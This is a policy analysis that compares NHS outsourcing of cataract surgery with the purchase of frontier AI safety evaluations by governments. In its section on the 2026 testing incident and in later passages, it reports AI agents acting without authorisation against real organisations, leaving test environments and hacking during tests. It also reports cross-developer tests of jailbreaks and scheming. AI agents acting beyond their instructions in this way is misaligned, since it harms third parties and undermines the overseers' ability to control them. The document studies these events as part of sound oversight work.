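If easy cases are overpriced, the natural remedy is to pay more for hard ones. The NHS does this for cataract operations, but the results suggest that it creates a new problem. Most operations fall into one of three payment groups, based on how many other health problems the patient has. In 2023–24, the provider received £998 for a case in the most complex group and £841 for one in the simplest. Patients are assigned to these groups based on the provider's own records.

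In NHS records for 2017–18 to 2023–24, private providers reported a larger share of the most complex cases than NHS hospitals did and a smaller share of the simplest. The complexity they reported also rose faster. This is unexpected, because private clinics often cannot give a general anaesthetic, and some do not accept patients who are severely obese or have trouble moving, so one would expect their cases to be simpler than the NHS's.

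The researchers who analysed these records think it very unlikely that private clinics were really treating the harder patients. They suspect the two sectors record the same sort of patient differently. Several of the 12 people they interviewed, who worked in eye care or managed it, thought some companies chose codes to increase their income.

One interviewee from the NHS described a dispute over when to record that a patient lives alone. Providers are supposed to record this only if it makes the patient stay longer, but some companies argued that ten extra minutes of conversation counted. The local NHS bodies that paid the bills often lacked the staff and expertise to challenge such claims.

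The records do not show which side was wrong. NHS hospitals may have failed to write down illnesses that would have earned them more, and a manager at one private company said that its surgeons did take on difficult cataracts. In 2007–08, when many of the earlier surgical centres still had guaranteed payments, private providers often recorded no diagnosis at all. They now appear to record more illnesses than the NHS does in cataract surgery, where a longer list can raise the price. The companies and the operations have changed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but money probably had some influence on what the providers recorded.

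### What makes an AI evaluation cheap or expensive

The cheapest AI evaluations are automated. The evaluator gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software marks the answers. Public benchmarks, sets of tasks that anyone can download, are cheaper still because somebody else has already paid to write them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts a light round of automated tests at a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results.

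Automated tests provide only weak evidence on the most important questions. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, since they do not resemble the way people use a model. Public tests are also becoming too easy. Axios reported in July 2026 that many frontier models now get high marks on routine hacking tests, and an AI scientist at Cisco suggested that companies might be training their models on the questions. A government would learn very little by paying to repeat a test on which every model scores 95%.

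Several things make an evaluation expensive:

- Experts' time. In expert red teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of a model. AISI says this gives deeper insight, but that it covers fewer subjects and usually tries each scenario only once.
- Human trials. Evaluators have to recruit people to try tasks with and without the model, and AISI considers such trials too slow and difficult to run for every danger.
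- Secret software flaws. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, looked into making a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments help to bid up the price. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.
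- Secrecy. For tests that draw on classified or other sensitive information, a private firm would probably need vetted staff and secure premises before it could start.

Some of these costs may fall. One frontier AI company told EquiStamp that its model could find new flaws by itself. If so, the evaluator would not need to buy any, but it would depend on an AI company's model to make the test and would need experts to check that the flaws were real. Computing costs are rising, according to Axios, because longer and more complicated tests use more computing power.

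### How a flat fee would sort the tests

The evidence that providers select their cases comes from hospitals, and the differences in cost between AI tests are fairly well documented in outline. It is an inference from these two facts that evaluators would select tests as surgical centres selected patients. No government has yet bought enough evaluations at a fixed fee to check this.

Here is an example with invented figures. A government wants ten tests. Eight are automated and cost £25,000 each, and two are human trials that cost £400,000 each. The total is £1 million, so the government offers £100,000 per test. A company that takes six of the automated tests spends £150,000, receives £600,000 and keeps £450,000. Whoever does the other four loses £450,000.

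Hard cases cost two and a half times as much as easy ones in the hospital example, and 16 times as much in this one. The real ratio might be lower or higher, because AISI's account gives the time tests take, not their price. If the gap is anywhere near this wide, an evaluator has much more to gain from choosing the easy cases than a surgical centre did.

AI evaluation would also have no provider that must take the hard cases. NHS hospitals could not turn patients away for being too ill, so the people whom private centres refused still got their operations. No evaluator has to run a human trial at a loss of £300,000. AISI might do it, because it has a budget and does not depend on fees, but only if it had staff to spare after the government had spent some of its money on overpriced automated tests. Otherwise the danger would go untested, with nobody in the position of a refused patient to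 complain.

A government could avoid much of this by letting bidders name a separate price for each test. The European Commission's tender came closer to this, with separate lots for different risks. But a single lot can still cover very different work. A contract to "evaluate biological risk" could require a few hundred automated questions or a trial with dozens of volunteers. To price the two separately, officials have to know what each should involve, and a government that knew this would have less need of outside help.

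Paying a higher fee for difficult tests would not solve the problem either. An evaluator could describe a routine test as "expert red teaming" because a biologist had spent an afternoon with the model, much as a cataract clinic might count a ten-minute conversation as a longer stay. Officials would need to check how the evaluator did the work as well as how it labelled it.

AI evaluators may be less driven by profit than this suggests. The first surgical centres were mostly run for profit, whereas METR is funded by donations and some other evaluators were founded because of concern about the dangers of AI. Some also want harder work than they are getting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm before it is released, which suggests testing models during training as well as just before launch. That would presumably take more time and much closer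 access. The hospital evidence therefore applies most to the companies that a large public contract might attract, and less to the small groups that do much of the testing now.

### Easy models and easy risks

Surgical centres could choose healthier patients for the same operation, or choose simpler operations. Similarly, an AI evaluator can choose models that are easy to test, or risks that are easy to test for.

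A model is easy to evaluate if its weights are public, or if its developer answers questions promptly and gives generous access. A hard one might be an unreleased model that the evaluator can reach only for a few days before launch, through a slow connection shared with other testers. Models that cheat, or detect that they are being tested, also take more work. If evaluators avoided the hard models, the government could find out by comparing a list of new models with a list of reports. It could also tell the evaluator which model to test.

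Selecting easy risks to test is harder to guard against. Suppose every new model gets a report covering hacking, chemistry and biology, but every evaluator tests biology with automated questions because a human trial would cost too much. Nobody would then know whether any of the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Comparing the reports would not reveal this gap, because every report would have it.

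The two kinds of choice also overlap, because the most capable models need the most expensive tests. AISI starts with quick automated tests. If the results are worrying or surprising, people investigate for a week or two and then, if necessary, for several weeks more. A weak model may need only the automated tests, so an evaluator paid a flat fee per model would profit most from obviously harmless models.

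A company paid a flat fee would also have a reason to hope that the first stage found nothing. Suppose a new model scores higher than any earlier model on an automated virology test. A public institute with a fixed budget can move people from other work to find out what the score means. The company would have to pay for several more weeks of experts' time out of its profit, or it could report the score, note that automated tests have limits, and move on to the next model.

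## Does buying from outside weaken a public body's own skills?

A public body needs one set of skills to do a job itself and another to judge the work of contractors. NHS cataract surgery offers evidence on both. Trainee surgeons got much less practice while private clinics were taking over routine operations, although the amount they get has since recovered. The officials who paid the clinics often lacked the expertise to supervise them, but that problem began before most of the clinics opened. AISI now has both sets of skills, and it seems to have learned how to judge tests largely by running its own.

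### How private clinics took over most cataract surgery

The researchers who suspected private clinics of generous billing codes also traced how the market grew. Stringer, Grigoroglou and colleagues (2026), in *Public service and private profit*, used records of about 4.7 million hospital admissions for cataract surgery between 2013 and 2024. The changes since 2018–19 are striking:

| | 2018–19 | 2023–24 | Change |
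|---|---|---|---|
| All NHS-funded cataract operations | 417,000 | 650,000 | +233,000 |
| Private providers' share | 22.4% | 56.8% | +34.4 points |
| Operations by private providers | 93,000 | 369,000 | +276,000 |
| Operations by NHS hospitals | 323,000 | 281,000 | −43,000 |

The total amount of surgery rose by 56% while NHS hospitals' own work fell by about 13%, so the clinics added far more surgery than the NHS lost.

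Nobody planned this. The "any qualified provider" rule let new clinics into the market. High-street optometrists, who find most cataracts during eye tests, could refer patients straight to a private clinic. The tariff reflected the costs of NHS hospitals, so a clinic designed for simple cataract operations could make a good profit. One chain grew from one site in 2015 to 52 in 2023. A senior NHS interviewee told the researchers that NHS England had no team responsible for how such markets worked.

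Waits at the private clinics fell, and several interviewees from both sectors thought quicker access was the greatest gain. Waits at NHS hospitals stayed level or rose slightly, so the benefit went mainly to the clinics' patients.

Stringer and colleagues describe these trends but do not test what caused them. Their figures cannot show how many operations NHS hospitals would have done without the clinics, especially as the pandemic stopped most planned surgery for part of 2020. They also had no clinical records of patients' eyesight, so they could not tell how many of the extra operations were necessary. They argue, plausibly, that the growth harmed other eye services, but they did not measure those services.

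### What happened to trainee surgeons

Eye surgeons learn by operating on routine cataracts. Under the old training rules, a trainee had to do 50 operations before entering the third year and 350 before qualifying. NHS hospitals let trainees operate under a consultant's supervision, but consultants at private clinics usually operate themselves. When a simple case goes to a private clinic, a beginner in the NHS may lose a chance to practise.

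The harder cataract cases stayed in the NHS hospitals that train surgeons. Iakovlev (2024), in *The opportunity of independent sector treatment centres for cataract training*, reported that a measure of complication risk rose from 1.5 to 1.8 in those hospitals, while it stayed at 1.3 in the private sector. Trainees' share of recorded cataract operations almost halved. A trainee wrote in Eye News that often only one patient on a hospital's operating list was suitable for a beginner.

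The low point came in 2022, when 35% of trainees had done 50 or fewer operations by the end of their second year, compared with 12% in 2019, according to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Analysis of cataract training provision in England* (2022). Of the trainees who needed practice in private clinics, only 6% agreed that it was easy to get. Some clinics had no microscope that let a supervisor watch the operation. The trainees' regional representatives knew of nobody in the first two years of training who had a placement in a private clinic, although beginners most need simple cases.

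NHS England's service specification already required any provider that did at least 50 cataract operations a year to offer training. But hospitals, clinics and purchasers each seem to have waited for someone else to arrange it. One training leader told the College that "no one knows who is meant to organise the process".

It is hard to say how much of the lost practice was due to the private clinics. *Outcomes of cataract surgery training among ophthalmology trainees in the independent sector* (Chen, Crothers and colleagues, 2025) states that the surge in private surgery reduced training opportunities. But the trainees who answered the 2022 survey had done much of their early surgery during the pandemic. One of their representatives also thought that underinvestment in NHS eye departments was at least as great a threat to training.

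The College then pressed for change for several years. Its 2022 blueprint asked private providers to be able, within two years, to train NHS doctors on at least 11% of whole cases in every region. Marshall (2023) reported in *Postcode lottery for cataract training in independent sector* that London and the south-west still had no private-sector training in December 2023. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2024) found that, among trainees who needed private-sector training, the share who found it easy to get rose from 8% in 2023 to 29% in 2024. That share rose to 39% in 2025.

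By then there were about 130 placements in private clinics, three times as many as in 2023. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Cataract training in the independent sector* (2025) also reports that the share of trainees who had done more than 90 operations by the end of their second year fell from 64% before the pandemic to about 35%. It has since returned to its old level, which the College credits to both the placements and the recovery of NHS services.

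Private providers still did well over half of all cataract operations in 2025. So the NHS could buy most of a routine service from outside and still train beginners, but somebody had to notice that trainees were losing practice and persuade the clinics to help. The College could notice this because trainees count their operations and answer a national survey every year. If a government outsourced its routine AI tests, its junior testers might lose practice in the same way, and no survey would record it.

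### Could purchasers supervise the clinics?

England's 42 integrated care boards buy most NHS care but do not perform surgery, so outsourcing could not take surgical experience away from them. They were weak at managing contracts. Stringer and colleagues found broad agreement among their 12 interviewees that the boards lacked the capacity, expertise and experience to buy cataract surgery well. One said that the NHS had not invested in its purchasers since before 2008, and that new staff learned from whoever sat next to them. Large private chains also had better legal resources when a dispute arose.

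The rules weakened the boards further. A provider with a contract in one part of England could open a clinic in another without a local contract and bill the local board, which had to pay even though it had set no quality standards for the clinic and could not inspect it. One interviewee described a fairly small area with seven cataract providers. A friend on a commissioning board told her that the board had to allow two new clinics there, although patients were waiting only two weeks.

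Boards that did have contracts did not always enforce them. An interviewee complained to purchasers that some clinics were leaving NHS emergency departments to deal with their patients' complications. The purchasers agreed that this broke the contract but would not end the contract. Another board reportedly spent an enormous amount of time checking its invoices and found many duplicate charges, with some patients' treatment split across several bills.

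A purchaser needs to know, for example, how artificial lenses differ. With some, the tissue behind the lens is more likely to cloud over, and the patient then needs laser treatment, for which the provider receives another payment. Private clinics' patients were more likely than NHS hospitals' patients to have this treatment within two years, and the gap has widened. One interviewee suspected a company of using cheap lenses. The figures do not prove this, since clinics might also offer the laser treatment more readily. But a purchaser that knew about the problem could have specified the lens, and Stringer and colleagues recommend that contracts do so.

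The interviews are weak evidence of how common these failures were, because the researchers found some interviewees through other people's recommendations, and many of the harshest quotations about purchasing come from one person in the NHS. A private-sector interviewee said that her company followed each board's rules even when it lost referrals as a result, but added that whether anyone audited its compliance was a separate matter.

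Still, the boards' experience is a warning about the second form of AI testing market, in which a public institute competes for work from a separate public body. That body would start out much like a care board, unless it hired people who had run AI tests.

### The staff and budgets of AISI and CAISI

Britain built its AI testing team from almost nothing. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement the institute published in June 2026, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. It calls them the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security.

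That is much faster than anyone could train a hundred eye surgeons. AISI can hire people who learned their skills in universities and companies, so it depends less than the NHS on training beginners and more on persuading experts to join and stay.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to recruit while paying less than the private sector. AISI's August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, the salary is a base of £74,605 plus a special allowance for technical staff, which makes up almost half the total. The director's post was advertised at £100,000 to £162,500. Early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and research free from commercial pressure also attract people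 to AISI.

Normal civil service hiring was another obstacle, because AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the Commission let AISI fill some specialist posts without the usual open competition. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on its use of the exception. The Commission says such exceptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, so AISI will probably have to keep replacing people. Its careers page already describes two of its early research leaders, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as former staff.

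DSIT plans to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and then £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget. Because tests are also becoming more expensive, AISI may have to buy more from outside or test less.

If AISI's team is the world's largest, CAISI has fewer than AISI's 100 or so technical staff. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no public reason. When CAISI expanded its voluntary testing, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the standards it would use were unclear. CAISI borrows experts from other parts of government, but they still need someone at the centre who knows how to test a model.

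### What a government needs to know to buy a test

If a government orders just "an evaluation of the model's hacking ability", the contractor decides most of what matters, such as whether the model's safeguards are on, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone could reverse the result. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. A real attacker can keep trying, so the government has to specify how persistent an attacker it is worried about.

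The same knowledge helps officials recognise a poor report. A result of no successes in 20 attempts is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time would still produce it in about one such test in 20. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a success. Officials also need to read some of the records of what the model did, and someone who has debugged such a test will think to check whether the model failed because it was not capable enough or because it refused, cheated or had a broken tool.

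To take over a failed contract, the government would also need the test questions and software, staff who could run them, and the developer's permission to keep using the model. A public fallback can quickly become too small. In cataract surgery, NHS hospitals would have to do 2.3 times as many operations to replace all the private clinics' work. Some of the clinics' surgeons also work for the NHS, but it would still have to find operating theatres. The NHS at least has a service it could expand, unlike a government that closes its public provider, as Britain did with the Forensic Science Service.

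AISI learns many of these things through its own work. Its hacking team builds simulated computer networks for models to attack and tests models before release. In October 2026 the institute recommended safety practices to developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it said drew on three years of testing, evaluation and research. This knowledge can also spread to other officials. More than 400 civil servants have taken an AI course that an AISI employee helped to develop, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

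Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to use this expertise in buying. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service then certify firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the common standard. This would make contractors' work easier to check, because officials could rerun part of a test without rebuilding it.

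They also point out that doing less testing before release would free up AISI's staff for other jobs. That is true in the short run, but AISI would then have less recent experience to draw on when writing its requirements. People can judge work they no longer do, as retired surgeons could judge a cataract contract, but knowledge of AI testing would go out of date sooner because both the models and the ways of testing them change within months. AISI would need to keep running some of the difficult tests to keep up, though it would not have to run every test.

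### What the 2026 testing incident revealed

AISI's own experience shows how hard it is to write a safe specification in advance. During its hacking test, its agents acted against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026 and then found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. When AISI disclosed this in August, it believed that nobody had suffered real harm.

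AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that would have blocked malicious behaviour, which made the test more like a real attack. But nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, and AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The task was close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more inventive methods, and they were more persistent than the testers expected.

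A smaller evaluator might have missed the problem. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong as in AISI's test, an evaluator that did only ten runs would have had more than a 40% chance of seeing no problem. This estimate is rough because the real runs were not fully independent, as some agents reused accounts and material that another had left behind. Still, it suggests that a contractor who saved money by doing fewer runs could easily have told the government there was no problem.

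The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. It now has to justify any internet access it gives an agent, monitors tests as they run, and designs them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Several of its teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Three weeks later, it added in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

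Any operator of dangerous tests would need similar protections, the authority to stop a test partway through, and enough money to survive a long pause. AISI went about two months without running its riskiest hacking tests, and its budget did not depend on finishing them. A firm paid per test would have lost income every week and had a reason to restart before it was ready.

Public ownership did not prevent the incident, though. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, fairly argues that the institute deserves greater scrutiny. AISI had written its own safety rules, run the test and then investigated what went wrong. If most of a government's expertise is in one institute, few other officials can tell whether that institute is careful enough. Experienced outside evaluators could check its work, which is a reason to have some even if AISI can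 do most tests itself.

Two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed similar incidents around the same time, in which their own agents got out of test environments or reached the open internet. So AISI's incident is not evidence that a contractor would have been safer, or that AISI was unusually careless. It does show that even experienced testers can leave an important protection out of their plans. A purchaser that had never run such a test would be unlikely to think of that protection before they did.

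### Skills the state cannot hire

The best argument for contractors is that some governments cannot recruit enough experts. DSIT has a second AI unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which was meant to save money across the civil service. In the year to March 2025 it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, and the department blamed recruitment delays. That June it had 46 employees, short of the 70 it had promised, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report.

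AISI is part of the same department and grew quickly, so the state can sometimes hire AI experts. But AISI had an unusual mission and could offer staff early access to the most powerful models. Other governments might not be able to match that, and AISI itself may struggle to if developers stop sharing models with it.

A contractor can offer market salaries that civil service rules do not allow, and can supply skills that a government needs only occasionally. An institute might need a virologist and a team to recruit volunteers for a three-month trial, then have no more work for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 12,500 jobs in Britain's wider AI assurance industry, which checks that AI systems work properly. Most of these workers probably do not test frontier models, but the industry is a far larger source of specialists than AISI's technical staff.

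Contracts do not immediately create more experts. If a firm wins a large contract and hires ten people from AISI, the government will pay more for the same skills and have fewer people left to check the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Supervising contractors adds to those staff's work, because they have to write the specifications, answer the contractors' questions and examine the reports.

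Outside help therefore works best for a government that already has some experienced testers. A government with none would gain the most from contractors' skills but could not tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one. Before signing its first large contract, it would do better to hire a few people who have run difficult tests, and to pay them enough that the winning bidder could not easily hire them away.

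## Can an AI developer be relied on to test a rival's model?

A government can rely on a developer to find faults in a rival's model that other people can check, but not to certify that the model is safe. Frontier developers have skills that many governments lack, and they gain when a competitor looks bad. But companies that test each other's models repeatedly have a reason to be lenient. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published real faults, though neither had much to lose.

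### Why a rival might be a good tester

Elon Musk has pushed hardest for AI developers to test each other's models. At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2026, he said that AI companies should let competitors evaluate their models instead of doing it themselves, because competitors would report any problems they found. He wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers to take part, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He argued that they could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator. Musk runs xAI, so his own company would test rivals' models and have its own tested by them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

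A frontier developer already employs people who look for weaknesses in very capable models, and it has the computing power for long tests. It can also use its own best model to attack a competitor's. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to design evaluations.

Rivalry could also correct a bias in ordinary evaluators, which have more to fear from a false alarm than from a missed danger. A competing developer that misses a danger loses a chance to win the other company's customers.

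### Too harsh or too lenient

The same motive could lead a developer to exaggerate the danger of a rival's model. It might describe the model as a serious biological threat because it repeated something from a textbook. If the report delayed the rival's launch by a month, the developer could gain far more in sales than the government was paying it for the test. Officials have some protection, since the rival will object and officials can ask to see the model's answers.

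Leniency is harder to detect. Suppose companies A and B test each other's newest models, both models have real faults, and each company can either report the faults honestly or play them down. An honest report delays the other company's launch, which costs that company 5 and is worth 2 to the tester. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's result and then B's:

| | B reports honestly | B goes easy |
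|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | −3, −3 | +2, −5 |
| A goes easy | −5, +2 | 0, 0 |

If the companies test each other only once, A does better by being honest whatever B does. A gets −3 instead of −5 if B is honest, and +2 instead of 0 if B goes easy on A. B is in the same position, so the government gets two honest reports. Musk's proposal depends on companies testing each other honestly in this way.

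But both companies do better when both go easy on each other's models (0 each) than when both report honestly (−3 each). If they expect to test each other again, each can go easy for as long as the other does, and report honestly from then on if the other does not. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, which means nine more rounds on average. A company that reports honestly while the other goes easy gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in each later round, or 27 on average, so it has no reason to do it.

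With these numbers, the truce can last if the chance of another round is at least 40%, which is the tester's gain from an honest report divided by the other company's loss (2/5). Leading developers release new models every few months, so the chance of another round would probably be much higher. The companies would not need a secret agreement, because each could see how harsh the other's report was.

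The threshold falls as honest reports become more damaging, which makes the truce easier to keep. If an honest report harms the other company by 10 and still benefits the tester by only 2, a 20% chance of another round is enough to sustain the truce. Musk told the conference that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned against it. Ehsan adds that the warning would leave a written record of a known risk, which lawyers could use in court. Musk presumably meant the liability as a reason for companies to take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason to prefer mild ones.

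The government could retest some models and fine companies that had played down faults. With a 90% chance of another round, the truce would break only if the expected fine for a lenient report were more than 2.5. If retesting exposed one lenient report in ten, the fine would have to be above 25, which is five times what an honest report costs the other company.

This model leaves out two reasons to test honestly: companies care about their reputations, and many of the people who would do the testing worry about AI risk themselves. A truce is also harder to keep among several companies, especially if the government assigns testers at random. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so the same ones would keep testing each other's. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market but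 would not make models much safer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran its own tests on four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API that software developers pay to use, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results in August.

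OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Claude:

- Claude was good at keeping to a customer's instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them. In one test, in which users tried to trick a model into revealing a password, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores.
- It was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
- When asked difficult factual questions, it declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers.
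- In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic rated o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for tasks such as making drugs.

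Each company published unflattering findings about the other, which suggests that they were not simply protecting each other. OpenAI also found that errors by its marking software had made Claude look worse in one jailbreak test, and once it allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3. A company that wanted to harm a competitor could have left the errors in, and an official who saw only the scores would not have known.

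Even a developer that tests in good faith can miss dangers in a competitor's model, because it knows its own models best. In one test from the exercise, OpenAI took conversations in which its staff had talked its own models into breaking their instructions, and replayed them to Claude. Claude did better than o3. OpenAI says it expected this, because its staff had aimed the attacks at its own models, and Claude may have other weaknesses that the test did not look for.

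A developer's tests can also favour its own models. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o4-mini beat Claude, but on Anthropic's tests it was among the models more willing to help with misuse. Both results could be right, since the tests measured different things. But a government that bought only OpenAI's jailbreak tests would have got a better impression of o4-mini than one that also bought Anthropic's misuse tests.

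Anthropic tested some subjects that OpenAI tested less, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI found these useful for checking that its models behaved well in unfamiliar situations. This difference in coverage is probably the best argument for using several testers, though they would not all have to be developers.

OpenAI said its report was not trying to make exact comparisons, because it had better access to its own models and knew them much better. It looked for kinds of bad behaviour a model might attempt, without estimating how likely they were in everyday use, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

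The stakes were also low. No government was paying for the tests, and neither company could delay the other's launch by finding a fault. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the reports came out, and said in its own report that GPT-5 had improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had found. A developer about to launch its most important model of the year might take criticism less calmly.

### The second deal

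The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. In 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a story in The Information, gives the main terms. Each company would have had access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage, but the companies then abandoned the deal for reasons that are not public.

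Even this contract would have left out the models that a government most needs to test. A developer bidding for the work would therefore need access that OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently unwilling to give each other in a binding agreement negotiated by their own lawyers.

Trade secrets are one likely reason. Ehsan points out that a tester learns what a competitor's model can do and where its safeguards fail. The tester also collects thousands of the model's answers, which it could use for distillation, or training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. A promise to delete the data helps only if the other company can verify the deletion, and the testers would still remember what they learned. The two companies already had reasons to distrust each other in 2025. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service.

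Ehsan thinks cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because the first company to agree to it takes on legal risks that its competitors avoid. The 2025 exercise makes this claim look a little too strong, at least for models already on sale. The argument is more convincing for unreleased models, where the commercial risks are much greater.

### What competition law might allow

Companies that test each other's unreleased models would learn about each other's plans. If one company knows that another will launch a much better model in March, it can bring its own launch forward or cut its prices. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating decisions like these, so exchanging safety information could create legal risk even if the companies do it only for safety reasons.

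In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support an American bill meant to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill.

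OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which reported his remarks, also described the chances of Congress passing any AI bill that year as slim.

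Sharing information about a biological threat is easier to defend than agreeing when to release a model. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should specially protect AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Testing between rivals could come to resemble such an agreement. If company A warns about company B's model and B postpones its launch, the two have in effect influenced when customers get a new product.

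A government contract would probably reduce the risk, because A would report to officials, who would decide what to do. Officials could also withhold the launch date from A. But A's testers would still see how good the model was, and in a small industry they might guess the launch date.

The largest developers may also set the standards for testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an AI safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If governments adopted its standards for their contracts, each of the three would have an incentive to favour tests that its own models already passed.

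### The Pentagon pays for risk forecasts

The US Department of Defense already pays frontier developers for advice about AI risk. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, mainly to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained by suing the government.

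The companies also agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The reason given in the contracts is that frontier developers have advanced methods of forecasting risk and know what the next models will be like, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Staff from all four companies were to take part in simulated crises with officials, and Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI.

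Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, says companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments instead. She told The Intercept that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have focused on dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also doubted that companies whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests were fit to help design safeguards.

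Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but the break-ins are weaker evidence for her view. They reflect badly on the companies' models, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that independent testers, including AISI, had similar trouble with those models. Her criticism of speculative risks is also debatable, since many people with no stake in an AI company take those risks seriously.

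Forecasting is also different from testing. The Pentagon has good reason to ask a company about its next model, because the company knows things about it that no outsider can. But officials may treat the answer as an assessment. Khlaaf raised this point in comments published by the AI Now Institute when the Pentagon announced the awards in 2025. She said that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that testing usually took much longer than these contracts seemed to allow. She also noted that the Pentagon had just halved the size of its own office for testing weapons and equipment.

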